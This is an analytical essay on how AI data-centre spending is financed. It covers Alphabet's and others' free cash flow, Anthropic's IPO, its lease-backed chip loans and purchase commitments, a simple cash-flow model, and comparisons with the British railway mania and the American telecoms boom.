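Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow sooner than its trend implied. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion on capex and took in $42.3 billion from operations, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that free cash flow had turned negative one quarter earlier, for the first time in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company. The third-quarter shortfall included a $5.2 billion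 payment for an old European fine, but without it Alphabet would still have been $3.9 billion short.

Meta's free cash flow was also negative in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable, while CNA reports that Microsoft's was positive and higher than analysts expected. The available figures for Amazon and Oracle are older. The Next Web (2026) puts Amazon's free cash flow at $1.2 billion for the year to March 2026, and Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source, puts Oracle's at minus $23.7 billion.

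| Company | When capex passes cash flow, on Epoch AI's trend | Latest free cash flow found |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | −$23.7 billion, before the third quarter |
| Amazon | Around June 2026 | $1.2 billion, year to March 2026 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion, third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative, third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive, third quarter of 2026 |

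These results fit Epoch AI's forecast but don't confirm it. Nobody seems to have published a combined figure for the five companies' third quarter, and Microsoft's surplus may have outweighed some of the deficits.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for equipment up front but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the same quarter and ended it with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. It also raised $41.1 billion by selling bonds and shares, more than four times its shortfall. It may need the money soon, because *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

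S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* gives a worse outlook than Epoch AI's trend. S&P expects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all five companies and at SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. That recovery partly reflects the general assumption in S&P's models that revenue will accelerate and capex will grow more slowly from 2028.

### Bonds, and promises that are not yet debt

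Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* reports late-2026 figures from Moody's, another rating agency, for Epoch AI's five companies plus CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The six companies had $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June, and Moody's expects them to spend more than $800 billion on capex in 2026. The gap is more than $156 billion, although the two figures cover different twelve-month periods.

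Companies are funding part of the AI build-out with bonds. JPMorgan estimates that companies worldwide raised $368 billion for AI capital spending in 2026 by selling investment-grade bonds, which have a fairly low risk of default. It expects them to raise $450 billion in 2027, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026).

The five largest companies had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026. Adjusted debt is a rating agency's measure of what a company owes, including obligations that work much like loans. The companies had also made $2.8 trillion of commitments that the rating agency Moody's mostly leaves out of that measure, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. A company normally records a lease as debt only when the building becomes available for it to use, so it can commit to many years of rent long before it reports any new debt.

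Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. It does not have to pay all this at once, but commitments make it harder to slow spending, because a company that stops selling bonds still has to pay for what it has already ordered.

### Shares in the developers

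OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous website. Even Alphabet raised $85 billion from shareholders in mid-2026, The Decoder reports.

In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, and about $79.4 billion of that went to the company, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. The rest went to its founders. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

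Anthropic went public in a falling market. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, partly because investors were worried about how AI companies were financing themselves. In early October people had talked of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion, but the final share price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including staff options. Investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Anthropic charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and the price rose another 17 percent on the first day.

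Anthropic has not yet needed most of the money it has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion. The offering brings that to about $237 billion, before fees and later spending. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and that its own capital spending was $482 million because other companies buy most of its equipment. For now, the reserve probably matters most as evidence that Anthropic can pay its future rent.

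Nearly a quarter of the $107.3 billion came from the private sale, and most of the buyers sell chips or computing to Anthropic. The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* describes Moody's concern about such "circular" financing. If AI companies own shares in one another, lend to one another and buy from one another, a downturn could hurt them all at once.

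### Borrowing against a lease

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified almost $50 billion of debt that outside investors have since provided for the plan.

The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom produces. Anthropic agreed to rent the equipment for five years from AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company created for a single transaction). Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend the vehicle the money to buy the equipment. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment.

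The vehicle holds the lease, the equipment and the debt together, so lenders can see which payments and assets secure their loan. They release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment.

The lease also turns a large purchase into a yearly bill. If the rent repaid all $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments at an average interest rate of 6 percent, Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year. That amount was close to Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but about an eighth of its annualised revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

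The lenders did not all accept the same risk. The debt has three parts, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom then pays most or all of what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Broadcom lends nothing at the start, but this vendor-supported financing helps it sell chips to a customer that might otherwise struggle to borrow so much. General Electric had no such cap on its losses when it offered nuclear plants at fixed prices.

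The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. But Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference, because the A2 lenders also come first in the order of repayment. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion:

| Equipment sells for | A1 and A2 lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom adds | B lenders receive |
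|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $2 billion of their $4.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

At $32 billion, Broadcom pays nothing, yet the B lenders lose more than half their money and the other lenders lose none. The B lenders would therefore want a higher rate even if Broadcom had not promised to support the others. If their lower repayment priority accounted for 1 percentage point of the 2.75-point gap in rates, Broadcom's support would be worth 1.75 points. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on the value of that support.

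The bound assumes that Broadcom's involvement does not help the B lenders. If Broadcom took over the lease and kept paying the rent, some of that money might reach them too. Their 8.5 percent rate would then already be lower than it would have been without Broadcom, and the support could be worth more than the gap. The gap also doesn't show how much Anthropic could have borrowed on its own. Lenders put up $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, but they might not have lent the other $30 billion without it at any reasonable rate.

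The rest of the debt is $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. At each site, a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that provides the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75 percent interest, perhaps because construction could run late and Google's support has limits. The five loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the $12 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a building, land and grid connection.

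Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. The strongest later evidence came on 26 October, when Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance another special purpose vehicle with $63 billion while technology shares were falling, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Broadcom's support covers less of this loan. After a default, it would pay only the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt and the sale price of the equipment. If Anthropic owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

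Broadcom's maximum liability under the second deal is about $43 billion. It has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic to cover some of the lease payments. These notes are loans that can turn into Anthropic shares. They normally carry 9 percent interest, but the rate rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets.

Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA points out that TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to rent to somebody else, because fewer customers use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, says that supplier guarantees can protect each lender while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could sell fewer chips just as its guarantees came due.

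### What Anthropic has promised to buy

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy at least a certain amount, often over many years. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay the minimum even if it uses less. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company explains in a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October left blank the total for the contracts it described. Tom's Hardware added them up and got $782 billion to $807 billion, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of roughly $800 billion.

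| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | About 161 | Five-year leases, from 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google and other TPU providers | 125–150 | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least 114.5 | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
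| Amazon | At least 110 | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | To May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only in cases such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure a building in time |
| AMD | Over 20 | First deliveries in 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

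Excluding SpaceXAI and the deliveries planned for 2028 to 2031 leaves about $537 billion, or two-thirds of the total. Anthropic cannot easily exit those contracts as long as its suppliers deliver. Tully's estimate is similar. He counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and calls 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, non-cancellable.

The SpaceXAI contract gives Anthropic the most room to cut back. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026. But SpaceXAI can cancel too, so Anthropic could lose the chips when it needs them.

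The total in the table mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against reading a similar sum by MarketWatch as a fixed liability. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic has since published its own total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its amended filing of 10 November. Almost all of this is for computing and infrastructure, with payments running until 2045.

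Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and its reserve could cover the whole amount three times over. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full, which is one and a half times that revenue. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing quickly for the company to afford what it has already ordered.

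### Who can still raise money

Investors became more selective in the autumn of 2026. On 28 October Alphabet's shares fell 10 percent in after-hours trading, after it reported slower growth in search advertising and a larger cash deficit than analysts had expected. Microsoft reported positive free cash flow the same day, and its shares rose more than 5 percent. But Alphabet can still borrow easily. Moody's considered Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to have some of the strongest balance sheets in the world and thought they were unlikely to lose their investment-grade ratings soon, according to a July CNBC report copied by Formosa Deportiva (*Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality*).

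Anthropic has plenty of cash too. OpenAI is harder to judge because it publishes much less about its finances and is not expected to go public before 2027.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them, are the most likely to run short of money. They pay for equipment upfront, but the income to repay their loans depends on keeping it in use and on customers renewing their contracts. The price of their debt fell that autumn as investors worried about this mismatch. Moody's rates CoreWeave Ba3, which is below investment grade, and warns that many private loans come due between 2027 and 2029, when weaker borrowers may have to refinance at higher interest rates.

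UBS estimates that neoclouds account for only about 8 percent of AI capital spending, compared with 80 percent for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together. It therefore expects delays and mergers among the neoclouds rather than a collapse in total spending. The neoclouds' problems could still spread to AI developers, because a supplier that can't borrow may not be able to deliver. Anthropic has contracts worth about $86 billion with two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda.

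Oracle is much larger than the neoclouds but is also under pressure. In July Moody's rated it Baa2, two steps above junk, with a negative outlook. Oracle has told investors that its capex will peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028. That year, it expects to pay for further growth without outside money. Before then, it plans to add 7 gigawatts of data centres, for a total of more than 10, and will need outside finance to do so.

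## Does private commercial finance move the point where growth slows?

Colliders stopped growing mainly because their public budgets stopped growing. American nuclear power depended mostly on private money, but reactor orders still collapsed when demand for electricity weakened. AI clusters are also commercial investments, but their owners can open them in stages and rent them to other users, which might let spending grow for longer. British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms around 2000 are useful tests of whether private finance delays a slowdown, because both grew very quickly on private money.

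### The argument for a later bend

The owner of an AI cluster can put the money it earns from customers towards a larger one. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Colliders earn no money, so a laboratory such as CERN has to ask governments for the whole price of the next one, and its budget can't grow that fast however good its physics is.

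A developer's revenue has to cover staff, research and the computing behind every answer before any of it can go toward the next cluster. Even at the profitable cloud companies, capital spending has been growing about three times as fast as operating cash flow. Revenue can replace a fixed budget only if it grows about as fast as the spending.

Private builders also don't need a legislature to renew their budget. No single body pays for all the AI clusters, so none could end them with one vote, as Congress could with the Superconducting Super Collider. Lenders can plan years ahead. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips as the first deal on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $700 billion.

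The 20 gigawatts are only planned, and lenders have to agree to each new deal. A developer that needs new money every year therefore faces something like the collider's annual vote in Congress. But if one lender refuses, another may accept at a higher interest rate, whereas the collider had no alternative to Congress.

Finally, an owner with too many chips can rent them out, as xAI did when it let Anthropic use all of its original Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2. This is an advantage over a collider, but it depends on someone else being short of chips. Renting gives much less protection if the whole industry has built too much, because all the owners will then be looking for tenants at once.

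### What modular construction adds

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go over budget, argues that builders should assemble such projects from many copies of a small unit. He told CleanTechnica (2024) that his group took five years to collect its first data, on 258 projects, and published it in 2002. The database now covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* gives the average cost overruns for energy projects. The last column applies those overruns to a hypothetical project estimated to cost $10 billion.

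| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Final cost of a $10 billion project |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | $22.0 billion |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | $17.5 billion |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% | $11.6 billion |
| Wind power | 13% | $11.3 billion |
| Transmission lines | 8% | $10.8 billion |
| Solar power | 1% | $10.1 billion |

A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders improve with practice, and a mistake with one panel costs very little. Flyvbjerg thinks building with repeated parts works for more complicated projects too. According to Oxford's Saïd Business School, his example is the Madrid Metro, which used one modular design for every station and was built faster and more cheaply than the industry average.

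A separate Boston University study covers 662 energy projects in 83 countries. On average, they cost 40 percent more than expected and took almost two years longer, according to the energy association AEA. Boston University reports that solar farms and transmission lines had the best record and often came in early or under budget. Two datasets now put solar power near the top, but neither isolates the effect of modular design. Solar farms are also simpler and much less dangerous than reactors, which would also make them easier to build on budget.

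Clusters have a lot in common with solar farms. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the price of a one-gigawatt site, and they arrive as nearly identical racks. The remaining third includes the grid connection and cooling, which depend more on the site. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of Flyvbjerg's book, notes that IT projects also tend to go disastrously wrong. Many of those are software projects, so the comparison with clusters is loose, but the 100,000 chips in a cluster used for one training run do have to work together.

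Modular construction also reduces how much an owner has to borrow. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion site in five yearly blocks of $2 billion, and each finished block brings in $0.6 billion a year after running costs.

| Year | Spending | Income from earlier blocks | New money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 billion | none | $2.0 billion |
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
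| 3 | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 4 | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5 | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion | none |

Leaving out interest, the company needs $4.4 billion in outside funding. If nothing could open until the whole site was ready, the company would need outside funding for all $10 billion.

Modular construction helps spending grow while customers are paying, but it also removes one reason to keep building when they aren't. In 2011, Congress had a good reason to finish the James Webb Space Telescope, because an unfinished telescope is useless. The owner of a half-built AI site can run the finished halls and cancel the rest.

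### The argument that private money has its own limit

Investors in a cluster expect a profit, but they may be willing to wait for it, and companies sometimes build to protect their existing business. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that established railways expanded in the 1840s to defend their positions, even though shareholder value fell sharply. Alphabet or Meta might likewise accept a poor return on a cluster if the alternative were losing its main business to a rival. Such a company can spend more than the cluster alone would justify, but only while the main business can pay for it.

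Investors also have to recover their money quickly, because chips may lose most of their value in five years. If capex grows 70 percent a year, purchases from five years ago equal only 7 percent of this year's, so replacing them adds little to the total bill. Replacement matters much more once growth stops. Better chips offset some of the replacement cost. If price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year, an owner can buy the same computing after five years for 19 percent of the original price. But rivals can buy it at that price too and will probably charge customers less, so the owner has to repay its loans before that happens.

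A more serious problem is that many loans depend on the same customer. Anthropic's payments ultimately support both the chip loan and the five data-centre loans described earlier. If six unrelated loans each had a 5 percent chance of default, the chance of all six defaulting together would be about one in 64 million. With one customer behind all six, it could be close to 5 percent. Lenders are better protected than this example suggests because Google and Broadcom provide support, but a guarantee moves the loss to another company and does not replace the missing customer.

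Lenders with the same worry may stop lending at about the same time. The largest cloud companies could keep building from their own cash flow, while a small company that borrows nearly everything could not. Existing contracts would also keep some money coming in for a year or two, and such contracts mattered a great deal in both earlier booms.

### A four-year cash-flow model

Leaving aside cash reserves, the money for a year's capex has to come from two places:

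capex = operating cash flow + new outside finance

If capex grows faster than cash flow, outsiders have to provide a growing share:

outside share after t years = 1 − (1 − starting share) × ((1 + growth of cash flow) ÷ (1 + growth of capex))^t

Suppose an industry starts with capex of $800 billion and cash flow of $640 billion, close to Moody's figures for the six companies described earlier. Capex then grows 40 percent a year, slightly less than UBS forecasts for 2027. Cash flow grows at the same rate as revenue.

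| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 800 | 1,120 | 1,568 | 2,195 |
| **Revenue grows 40% a year:** cash flow | 640 | 896 | 1,254 | 1,756 |
| Outside finance | 160 | 224 | 314 | 439 |
| Outside share | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Revenue grows 20% a year:** cash flow | 640 | 768 | 922 | 1,106 |
| Outside finance | 160 | 352 | 646 | 1,089 |
| Outside share | 20% | 31% | 41% | 50% |

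If revenue keeps pace, the industry must raise about $1.1 trillion over the four years. If revenue grows half as fast, it must raise $2.2 trillion, almost half of it in the final year. The slower case is closer to recent experience, since the cash flow of the five largest companies has been growing about 23 percent a year. For comparison, JPMorgan expects investment-grade bonds to provide $450 billion for AI in 2027.

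If revenue grows 20 percent a year and outsiders provide at most $500 billion in any year, capex reaches $1,422 billion in year three and $1,606 billion in year four. Its growth slows from 40 percent to 27 percent in year three and 13 percent in year four, though spending still sets a record every year.

If outsiders instead stop providing new money in year four, capex falls to the company's cash flow of $1,106 billion, 22 percent less than the year before. Interest at 7 percent on the earlier borrowing would reduce it by roughly another $70 billion, and repayments would reduce it further. A company that relied on outsiders for nine-tenths of its capex would have to stop almost all construction.

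The model does not specify how much revenue would satisfy investors. UBS estimates AI capex in 2026 at about $1 trillion, which would buy 26 of the one-gigawatt sites described earlier. Assuming a 10 percent return and chips that last five years, users would have to pay the owners about $245 billion a year for five years, including operating costs. Smaller payments for the buildings would continue after that.

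That money covers only the computing. If developers spend half their revenue on computing and the rest goes to staff, research, sales and profit, their customers have to pay about $490 billion a year, around seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the chips last only three years, the figure rises to $680 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to earn all of this, because some of the equipment improves Google's and Meta's advertising and some serves ordinary cloud customers. But $490 billion a year would repay only one year's capex. Repaying five years of capex at $1 trillion a year would require revenue of about $2.5 trillion a year.

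### British railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for practically all of Britain's railways, but governments elsewhere were heavily involved. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives modern historians' reconstructed figures for investment and the size of the economy.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 |
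| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 |

Investment roughly doubled every year from 1844 to 1847 and peaked at 7.3 percent of GDP. The same share of today's American GDP would be about $2.2 trillion, more than twice what UBS expects the world to spend on AI in 2026.

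The companies did need Parliament's permission, because they wanted the power to force landowners to sell. That gave Parliament a chance to slow the boom, but it approved 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, two years before investment did. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, attributes the delay to how railways sold their shares. An investor might pay a £1 deposit on a £20 share and promise the rest. As construction went on, the railway "called" for more money, up to the full £20. Anthropic's long-term supply contracts have a similar effect, since much of the money is due whether or not Anthropic still wants the chips. Railway directors also preferred finishing a line that would earn a little to abandoning it and earning nothing. Even so, companies had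 built only about half of the 8,000 approved miles by the early 1850s.

The boom ended because the new lines cost too much and earned too little. Promoters had promised that a mile of railway would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that the actual cost was 50 to 100 percent higher and that the new lines mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Yearly revenue was therefore 2.5 to 5 percent of the construction cost instead of 10 percent, and the companies still had to pay for coal and staff out of it. An index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Many investors had hoped for dividends of 10 percent, but in 1850 ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83 percent (Odlyzko, 2024, *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*).

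Total railway revenue kept growing throughout the crash. It rose 2.5-fold, from £5.0 million in 1844 to £12.7 million in 1850, but the capital invested in the railways rose 3.2-fold. Fast revenue growth at AI developers is therefore weak evidence that the investment will pay off, unless the cost of the equipment is growing more slowly than revenue.

By 1852, investment had fallen 78 percent from its peak, but the railways' yearly revenue doubled to £26.4 million between 1850 and 1860. The boom gave the country a good transport network, although most people who bought ordinary shares during it did badly.

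An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, was about half as large as the one in the 1840s. Investment fell 56 percent between 1839 and 1843, but the lines later earned more than government bonds paid. Investors in the 1840s remembered this success, which helps explain why they ignored the warnings. A fall in spending therefore doesn't prove that the spending was a mistake, but investors who recover from one fall may not recover from the next.

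The boom of the 1860s added about 5,000 miles to a 10,000-mile network. By then, investors distrusted ordinary shares but would still buy bonds and preference shares, which pay a dividend before ordinary shares do. Contractors and financiers got around the legal limits on borrowing, and investors didn't realise how much debt the companies were carrying. Short-term interest rates rose to levels that hurt ordinary businesses, yet the boom continued until financial crashes in 1866 and 1867. Lenders can reliably limit borrowing only if they can see what a borrower owes. AI companies do disclose their future leases, but Moody's excludes most of them from its usual measure of debt.

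### American telecoms around 2000

In the late 1990s, American phone and cable companies rushed to build networks for the internet. The *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), from the industry trade association USTelecom, puts broadband providers' capital spending at $55.1 billion in 1996 and $118.1 billion in 2000. The 2000 peak is about $220 billion in 2025 dollars and was a little over 1 percent of American output at the time.

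*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that changes in technology and regulation had made the industry's future very hard to forecast. People in the industry claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, which is almost 17-fold growth a year. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, reports that traffic was actually doubling about once a year. A company that believed the claim would have prepared for traffic to grow about 276-fold over two years, when the actual growth was about fourfold.

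Better technology made the glut worse. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the length of their long-distance fibre about fivefold, while new equipment let each fibre carry up to 100 times as much. Total capacity could therefore grow about 500-fold, but demand grew only around fourfold. Deseret News reported in June 2001 that 95 percent of fibre-optic lines were idle. Carriers objected that this figure was misleading because it included fibre they had not yet connected to equipment, but the price of one type of ten-year contract had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million, which showed that connected fibre was plentiful too.

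As with the railways, spending continued after conditions had worsened. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* reports that capex peaked in 2000, two years after revenue, partly because companies had signed construction contracts lasting two or three years. Capex then fell 6 percent in 2001, 35 percent in 2002 and 21 percent in 2003, to $57.0 billion, a fall of 52 percent over the three years. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, found a similar fall of about 50 percent among local phone companies, whose debts grew by nearly $1 trillion during the slump.

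The industry has never regained its peak, even without adjusting for inflation. Capex was $102.4 billion in 2022, and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* gives a figure of $89.6 billion for 2024. The slowdown lasted more than two decades, although internet traffic grew enormously in that time.

Companies later used some of the fibre, but Communications of the ACM describes miles of cable from the 1990s that they never connected, even as they laid new cable elsewhere. Some carriers had buried several empty pipes beside the one they used and later pulled better fibre through them. A later owner of an AI site could likewise reuse the building and grid connection, but these make up only about a third of the cost. The chips would lose value much faster than a railway line or an empty pipe.

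AI investors also have an advantage that telecoms investors lacked. Most of the fibre was unused in 2001, whereas AI chips were so scarce in 2026 that rental prices rose. But builders are ordering equipment for 2028, and today's prices are weak evidence of how much customers will want then.

### How private money changed the booms

Private finance probably allowed spending to peak at a higher share of the economy. Spending on British railways reached 7.3 percent of the economy in a single year, compared with 0.8 percent for NASA during Apollo and 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project. American telecoms spending also exceeded both of these government programs. AI capex is approaching 3 percent of American output, by Epoch AI's calculation, although some of that spending is in other countries. Private spending can reach such levels without any government deciding that the total is worthwhile,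 because each company decides only about its own project.

It is harder to tell whether private finance delayed the slowdown in growth. Spending continued for about two years after railway share prices and telecoms revenue peaked, because investors and companies had already promised the money. But rapid growth had lasted only three or four years in each case, compared with half a century for colliders. The evidence supports little more than a delay between the first bad news and the slowdown.

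The fall was certainly steeper than under a fixed public budget such as CERN's, but no steeper than when a public project is cancelled, since the Superconducting Super Collider lost all its funding in one vote. These two booms are famous because they ended badly, so they may exaggerate how far private investment usually falls.

Commercial spending can fall much more sharply than the demand forecast behind it. Suppose companies own $2 trillion of equipment and expect enough customers to justify $3 trillion, so they plan to buy $1 trillion more. If they then decide that demand will justify only $2.4 trillion, they need to buy just $0.4 trillion. A 20 percent cut in the forecast has reduced new spending by 60 percent, even though customers may still be buying more than they did the year before. Companies also have to replace some of the equipment that wears out, which softens the fall a little.

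Private finance replaces a fixed budget with a condition on returns, which can allow much more spending than a public budget would, or much less. Governments were willing to spend around $1 billion a year on the Large Hadron Collider, but no bank would have paid for it because it had nothing to sell. Investors will pay for a trillion dollars of AI equipment if they expect about $490 billion a year in revenue. If they come to expect half that revenue, they could justify only half as much equipment and may not need to buy any more for several years.

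Revenue growth relative to capex is a better guide to where growth in AI spending will slow than the size of the largest science projects, which is a poor one. Recent trends suggest a slowdown within a few years unless revenue grows faster or outside investors accept a much larger share of the risk. Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows that revenue growth can accelerate dramatically, at least for one company.

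### State support

Governments could also provide some of the missing money. Most American states already do so indirectly by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax. A federal law of July 2025 also lets companies deduct the full price of new equipment from their taxable profit in the first year. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $210 million in the first year instead of over several years. The deduction mostly postpones the tax, and it helps Alphabet more than a developer with no taxable profit, but it increases cash flow while capex is growing.

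In an October 2025 letter to the White House's science office, OpenAI proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts for the electricity grid. The credit could be worth up to $13 billion for a one-gigawatt site. In the slower case of the cash-flow model, it would delay the rise in the outside share by 2.8 years. If the share of cash flow spent on capex keeps growing 1.38-fold a year, as it has recently, the delay would be only about 16 months.

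If the credit applied to half of the $1 trillion that UBS expects companies to spend in 2026, the government would lose $175 billion in one year, almost the entire cost of Apollo. Congress would have to approve the credit and could later repeal it, so developers would again depend on the kind of political decision that ended the Superconducting Super Collider.

A loan guarantee would cost the government much less at first. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Loan guarantees helped keep the Vogtle reactor project going when private lenders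 might have given up, which shows why they appeal to borrowers. Guarantees for AI would also leave taxpayers with part of the loss if AI revenue disappointed.

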